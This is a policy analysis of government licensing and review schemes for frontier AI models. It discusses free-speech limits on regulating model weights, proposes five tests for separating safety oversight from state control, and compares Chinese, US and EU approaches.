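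The closest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, share a program called Snuffle. According to the legal website Lawfare, a district court held that the program's source code was speech because people can read it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the appeals court did not extend speech protection to object code and that the case set no binding precedent.

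Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code. Training algorithms probably count as speech because engineers discuss them and publish them in readable form, but people don't communicate ideas by exchanging a trillion parameters. Another Lawfare article similarly argues that a limit on transmitting weights is lawful because it targets what the weights can do rather than what they express.

The opposing view is that a model's purpose is to produce language, so its working parts are hard to separate from its expressive ones. Another Lawfare article accepts that governments can regulate AI but warns that courts will strike down laws that are careless about which part of a system they restrict. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

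Mark and Scher identify four such protections: clear standards for approval, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify any refusal. The secret framework would not meet the requirement for clear standards if it became compulsory. Courts apply less demanding requirements to rules that regulate only when, where or how speech happens, regardless of its content.

A safety test may not qualify for that easier treatment, because testers often judge a model by what it writes. A court might then require the government to show that the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a ban on models that explain how to make biological weapons could pass. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government ban training terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without proof that an attack was near. An American version of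 China's rule against criticising one-party government would almost certainly fail, and so would a secret demand that a company change its model's political answers before release, which the Center for American Progress fears officials might make.

A developer that must deposit a copy of its weights can still publish its model, so the duty alone does not raise the free-speech objection to restricting publication. That objection does apply if the law forbids release until officials have received the copy, as S. 2938 would. Registries can also raise free-speech questions, because courts limit the government's power to make companies speak.

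Even if the government wins the free speech argument, Mark and Scher expect courts to require new legislation before an agency takes on a power as important as approving AI models. They also warn that an agency's usual procedures may be too slow for the technology.

### Five tests

A scheme can give officials real power and still serve safety if its rules limit what they may do. Five questions help to judge those rules:

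1. **Are the criteria public?** A developer should be able to tell beforehand whether a model is covered and what could lead officials to restrict it. The test questions can stay secret.
2. **Is the purpose limited?** The rules should say which dangers officials may look for, and forbid them to use the model or the information for anything else.
3. **Can someone independent review the decision?** Outside experts should be able to check the technical finding, and a court should be able to overturn the order.
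4. **Does a separate custodian hold any weights?** The agency that wants to open a deposit should need someone else's agreement. A scheme that collects no weights avoids the problem.
5. **Do findings change safety decisions?** A bad result should lead to a repair, a delay or a restriction, and a good one should end the review.

The Atlantic Council proposes rules that would help with several of these problems. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria, CAISI would evaluate the model, and export officials could restrict the model only after a written finding. Congress would see that finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. The Council also warns that companies may share less with CAISI if their disclosures can trigger enforcement.

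| Scheme | Public criteria | Limited purpose | Independent review | Separate custodian | Findings change decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing regime | Partly: officials publish the pass marks, but the rule on who must file is vague | No: it combines consumer protection with political control | Weak: the CAC tests and decides, and courts answer to the Party | Not needed: filing does not require weights | Yes, but the standard requires no questions on weapons or hacking |
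| US review in 2026 | No: the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished | Unclear: the order focuses on hacking, but the rules on use are secret | Weak: CAISI belongs to the department that shut down Fable | Unknown: the terms of access are secret | Yes for Fable; the public cannot tell for GPT-5.6 |
| S. 5061 (bill) | Partly: a board would write the tests, perhaps after the duty began | No: the access rules do not limit the NSA's own use | Partly: outside experts could test models | No: the NSA could hold the copy itself | Not reliably: developers could ignore the advice |
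| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 bill) | Mostly: the text defines the models and the catastrophic risks | Mostly: its emergency powers concern catastrophic risk | Yes: licensed auditors and courts, though developers choose the auditors | Not needed: it requires no deposit | Yes: officials could suspend a model |
| EU AI Act | Mostly: the Act sets out the test for systemic risk | Yes: officials may ask only for necessary data and must later delete it | Partly: the Commission can appoint outside experts, and EU courts can review its fines | Not needed: officials get access, not a copy | Yes, but nothing requires an evaluation before release |

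The FRONTIER Act and the EU rules are closest to safety oversight, although both would let officials take a model off the market. S. 5061 is closest to state control, even though the NSA could not block a release. Whether officials can block or withdraw a model is therefore a poor guide to whether a scheme is mainly about control. The purpose of the power and who can check how officials use it matter more.

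China's regime shows that clear criteria are not enough. Its published pass marks make it fairly clear how a company can get a filing number, but some of them measure obedience to political rules. A company that does badly faces real consequences, and to avoid them it may have to make its chatbot less candid rather than safer.

The US review has the opposite weakness. Its stated concern, hacking, is a legitimate safety issue, and officials have shown they can make companies act. But they have kept secret most of what outsiders would need to judge whether they use that power for safety. The White House could publish the framework without a new law and withhold only the technical details. A later administration could withdraw the framework just as easily, so the Atlantic Council wants Congress to write the criteria into law.
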